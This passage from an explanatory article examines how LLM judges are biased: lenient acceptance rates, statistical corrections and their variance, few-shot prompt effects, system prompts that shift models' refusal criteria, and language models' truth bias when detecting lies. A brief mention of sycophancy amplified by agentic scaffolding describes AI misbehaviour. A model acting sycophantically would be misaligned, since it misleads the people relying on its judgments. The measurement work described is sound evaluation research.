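| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 68.7% |
| d′ | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| c | −1.21 | −0.45 |

Gemini scores lower than the other judge on overall accuracy but higher on balanced accuracy. The two have about the same discriminability, so Gemini seems to be stricter without being better at telling the classes apart.

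Combining the judges' votes does little to remove a bias they share. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, and more than a quarter of them got past all 14 judges. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges do. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Its estimates of the share of valid comments were within 2.8 percentage points of the truth for all six models, while the worst single judge was off by 17.6 points for one of them. The veto still depends on human labels, because the researchers used them to choose the four-vote threshold.

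Their other remedy is a regression that estimates each judge's two rates together with each model's share of valid comments, using the human labels as an anchor. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. However, five of the six models had shares between 92.8% and 95.4%, which makes them easy to predict. Simply guessing the average of the other five for the sixth model would give an average error of only 2.3 points.

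### Correcting the reported share

Let θ be the true share of valid outputs, q₁ the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of all outputs. If 60% are valid and the judge's rates are 96% and 25%, this is

0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.876

The judge therefore marks 87.6% of outputs as valid. If the developers improve the system until 80% of its outputs are valid, the judge marks 91.8% as valid, so a gain of 20 points looks like a gain of about 4. The reported share can only range from 75% to 96%. The reported share is too high whenever the true share is below about 95%, and the error grows as the system gets worse. This judge would seem fairly accurate on strong systems like those that Jain and colleagues tested, but would be badly wrong about weak ones.

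Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this is 0.126 / 0.21, which recovers the 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this estimator, which comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease.

The correction requires a judge that can tell valid outputs from invalid ones. If q₀ and q₁ add up to 1, the judge accepts both kinds equally often and the formula divides by zero. For the model that called most objects small, the two values are 72% and 26%, which add up to 98%, so nobody could use its verdicts to estimate how many objects in a new set are small.

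Even with a better judge, the correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any sampling error in p by nearly five. The tester also has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set of outputs that people have labelled, which adds more error. If the judge assesses n outputs, and the calibration set contains m₀ invalid outputs and m₁ valid ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

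[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels of each kind, the example has these 95% margins:

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw share | 87.6% | 2 points |
| Corrected share | 60% | 22 points |
| Corrected share, unlimited judged outputs | 60% | 20 points |
| 200 human labels on a random sample, no judge | 60% | 7 points |

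The raw share has the smallest margin and the only wrong estimate. Having the judge assess more outputs barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the calibration set. With a judge this lenient, people would do better to label a random sample of the outputs themselves instead of using the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge's two rates are equal and it can assess any number of outputs, both rates must be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. That threshold is for the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are valid. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

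For small samples, they adjust the interval by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind q₀ and q₁, making a similar adjustment to p, and shifting the interval's centre slightly. In simulations of a judge with rates of 90% and 70%, these intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw share almost never did, except where the raw share was close to the true share.

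They also give a rule for dividing the human labels between valid and invalid outputs, but it assumes both rates are close to 100%. For the judge in the example, the rule would assign about 76 of 200 labels to invalid outputs, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 119. An even split would therefore be better than the rule.

### Error rates that differ between kinds of output

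The correction still works if the share of valid outputs in the new data differs from that in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that several other methods are then biased, including prediction-powered inference, which adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts to the raw share. But their own method assumes that q₀ and q₁ stay the same, and they warn that response length, style or the type of prompt might change them.

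Suppose a judge rejects 45% of outputs with obvious errors and 5% of those with subtle errors. A calibration set with equal numbers of both gives a q₀ of 25%. The judge then assesses three systems, each with 60% valid outputs:

| Errors in the new system | Judge's raw share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Half obvious, half subtle | 87.6% | 60% |
| All subtle | 95.6% | 98% |
| All obvious | 79.6% | 22% |

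The correction makes the estimate worse for the last two systems. The system with subtle errors appears almost perfect, although it is no better than the others.

The mix of errors varies between real systems. In the study of programming feedback, 40 of GPT-4's 123 invalid comments referred to code not in the student's program, compared with 3 of 64 for Qwen Coder Plus. If judges catch such comments more easily than other mistakes, a rejection rate measured on one model will be wrong for the other. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their regression also assumes constant rates.

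Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for each group, such as short and long responses, then correcting within each group and combining the results. The tester has to know which groups matter and needs enough human labels of both classes in each.

### Examples in the judge's prompt

A judge's prompt can also make it lean toward one verdict. Developers often include a few graded examples to show what they want, and many of these are good answers. The prompt that Jain and colleagues published for their judges has one worked example, with the verdict "valid".

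Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how such examples affect Llama-3.1-8B. The model saw four graded examples, then compared answers to questions about videos against reference answers. The researchers changed only the examples. Two people graded 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

On the NExT-QA dataset, the human consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts of false accepts and false rejects.

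| Graded examples | Answers accepted by the judge | Good answers accepted | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 63% | 54% |
| 2 and 2, second set | 55.0% | 68% | 62% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 94% | 24% |

Examples skewed towards acceptance gave this judge almost the same two rates as the lenient judges of programming feedback. Its acceptance rate rose to 29.5 points above the human rate, and to 19.5 points above on the other dataset, MSVD-QA. An equal skew towards rejection had no comparable effect, leaving the acceptance rate 1.5 and 0.5 points above the human rate. The d′ calculated from the counts is 0.84 with the examples skewed towards acceptance and between 0.43 and 0.93 with the others, so the examples mainly moved the criterion.

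Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so examples skewed towards rejection had to overcome that leaning first. Their figures provide little support for this. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA, and its acceptance rate on MSVD-QA was within 2.5 points of theirs in either direction.

The researchers tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the lenient set also had a different mix of question types. They argue that the mix cannot explain such a large jump, since accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. With a single graded example in the prompt, the judge's acceptance rate was also higher if that example was an accepted answer, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA. So the evidence that examples can make this judge lenient is fairly good, but the evidence that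 they can't make it strict is weaker, because it rests on one set of examples and a moderate skew.

Balancing the examples takes almost no effort, but it does not make the judge reliable. Even with balanced examples, this judge rejected only 54% to 62% of the bad answers on NExT-QA.

### Refusals

A safety test usually measures how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it refuses safe ones. If a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) makes a model refuse more unsafe requests, the prompt may have helped the model recognise them or made it refuse more of everything.

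In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used signal detection theory to separate response bias from discriminability in 13 models. They treated an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as "yes", so a lower criterion c means the model is more willing to refuse. They wrote 72 system prompts of eight types, which told the model to prioritize, for example, refusing harmful requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. Each type came in three levels of clarity, from a vague principle to explicit rules with instructions for uncertain cases.

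The table gives effect sizes as partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| | All 13 models | Ten open models | All 13 models, same 28 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt type, effect on d′ | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Prompt type, effect on c | 0.286 | 0.360 | 0.215 |
| Clarity, effect on d′ | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Clarity, effect on c | 0.188 | 0.260 | 0.098 |

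The prompts changed the criterion (c) much more than discriminability (d′), and clarity never significantly affected discriminability. The average c was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The choice of model affected both measures far more than the prompt did, with effect sizes above 0.9.

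The ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 because of the cost. Of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered, only 8 were unsafe, so each one changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′, at 4.08, but that is weak evidence that it is better than the other models. The finding about prompts is better supported because it also holds for the ten open models alone.

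The definition of a refusal also affects the results. A model that responds to an unsafe request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative is counted as having missed it, even though it provided nothing harmful. A low d′ can therefore come from a different way of handling unsafe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth had Llama-3.1-8B classify the responses and used other judgments to settle disagreements. One person checked 105 responses and agreed with 68.6% of the final labels. Most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

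### Judging whether a message is a lie

Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. People tend to have it, and language models often do too. The models in these studies classify a message's author as lying or honest based on the text, whereas truth probes use a model's activations.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, collected arguments from people who either believed what they were arguing or did not. Someone who thinks that camels store water in their humps is being deceptive when arguing that the humps contain fat, although the argument is correct. The researchers also used several existing datasets. With a simple prompt, Mistral-7B had these results:

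| Texts | Share of lies | Lies detected | Truths recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German arguments, first collection | 64% | 6% | 97% | 39% |
| German arguments, second collection | 50% | 8% | 95% | 51% |
| English arguments | 50% | 23% | 81% | 52% |
| Personal narratives | 54% | 7% | 92% | 46% |
| Opinions | 50% | 59% | 93% | 76% |

Mistral-7B treated the two German collections almost identically, but its accuracy differed by 12 points because the first contains more lies. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy depended even more clearly on the mix of truths and lies. On the personal narratives, it classified every truth correctly and, to two decimal places, none of the lies, so its accuracy was 46%, the share of truths.

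Most everyday messages are honest. If only 10% were lies, a model with Mistral-7B's rates on the second German collection would be right 86% of the time:

0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.863

It would still miss 92% of the lies, and a program that called every message honest would score 90%.

The much better result on opinions may come from regularities specific to that dataset. Conventional classifiers also did well on it, while every method was close to chance on the new arguments. Velutharambath and colleagues examined Mistral-7B's explanations and found that it often treated factual accuracy or a sincere tone as a sign of honesty. A model that relies on accuracy will label a writer honest for correctly saying that camels' humps contain fat, even if the writer doesn't believe it.

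Asking the smaller models to reason step by step reversed their truth bias, so they called more messages lies. In the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the truth bias appeared with every prompt tested. Neither change improved detection much. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from 2025 on newer models. Reasoning models judged 59.3% of messages honest on average, compared with 71.0% for other models, although the difference was inconsistent. Early models had judged between 67% and 99% of messages honest.

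Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, varied the prompt more systematically. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the principles of seven theories of deception, and in half of the runs also gave them passages from the research behind each theory. The models made 39,200 judgments on 700 statements from five datasets. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, and the models called 58.3% of the statements honest. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of truths and lies. If the split was exactly even, the models recognised about 63% of the truths and 46% of the lies.

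Depending on the theory, the share of statements judged honest ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%, but accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. The share was lowest with a theory that honest people offer details others could check, and highest with one that people are honest by default. If half the statements are lies, a model that calls 88.1% of all statements honest can detect at most 24% of the lies. Adding the research passages did not significantly change accuracy and lowered the share judged honest by less than 3 percentage points.

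Accuracy varied much more between theories on interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game (from about 30% to 73%) than on trial testimony or statements about friends. When truths and lies are equally common, a leaning towards one verdict cannot push accuracy down to 30% by itself, so with some theories the models may have read the cues in those interviews backwards. An earlier study by Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned towards "honest" on statements about friends and towards "lie" on videos of cheating interrogations, so a correction measured on one kind of message could make the results worse on another.

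These detectors are also poor tools for estimating how common lies are. The correction for AI judges applies here, with lies in place of valid outputs. For a detector that flags 8% of lies and 5% of truths, q₀ + q₁ − 1 is only 0.03. An error of one percentage point in the share of messages it flags would change the estimated share of lies by 33 percentage points.
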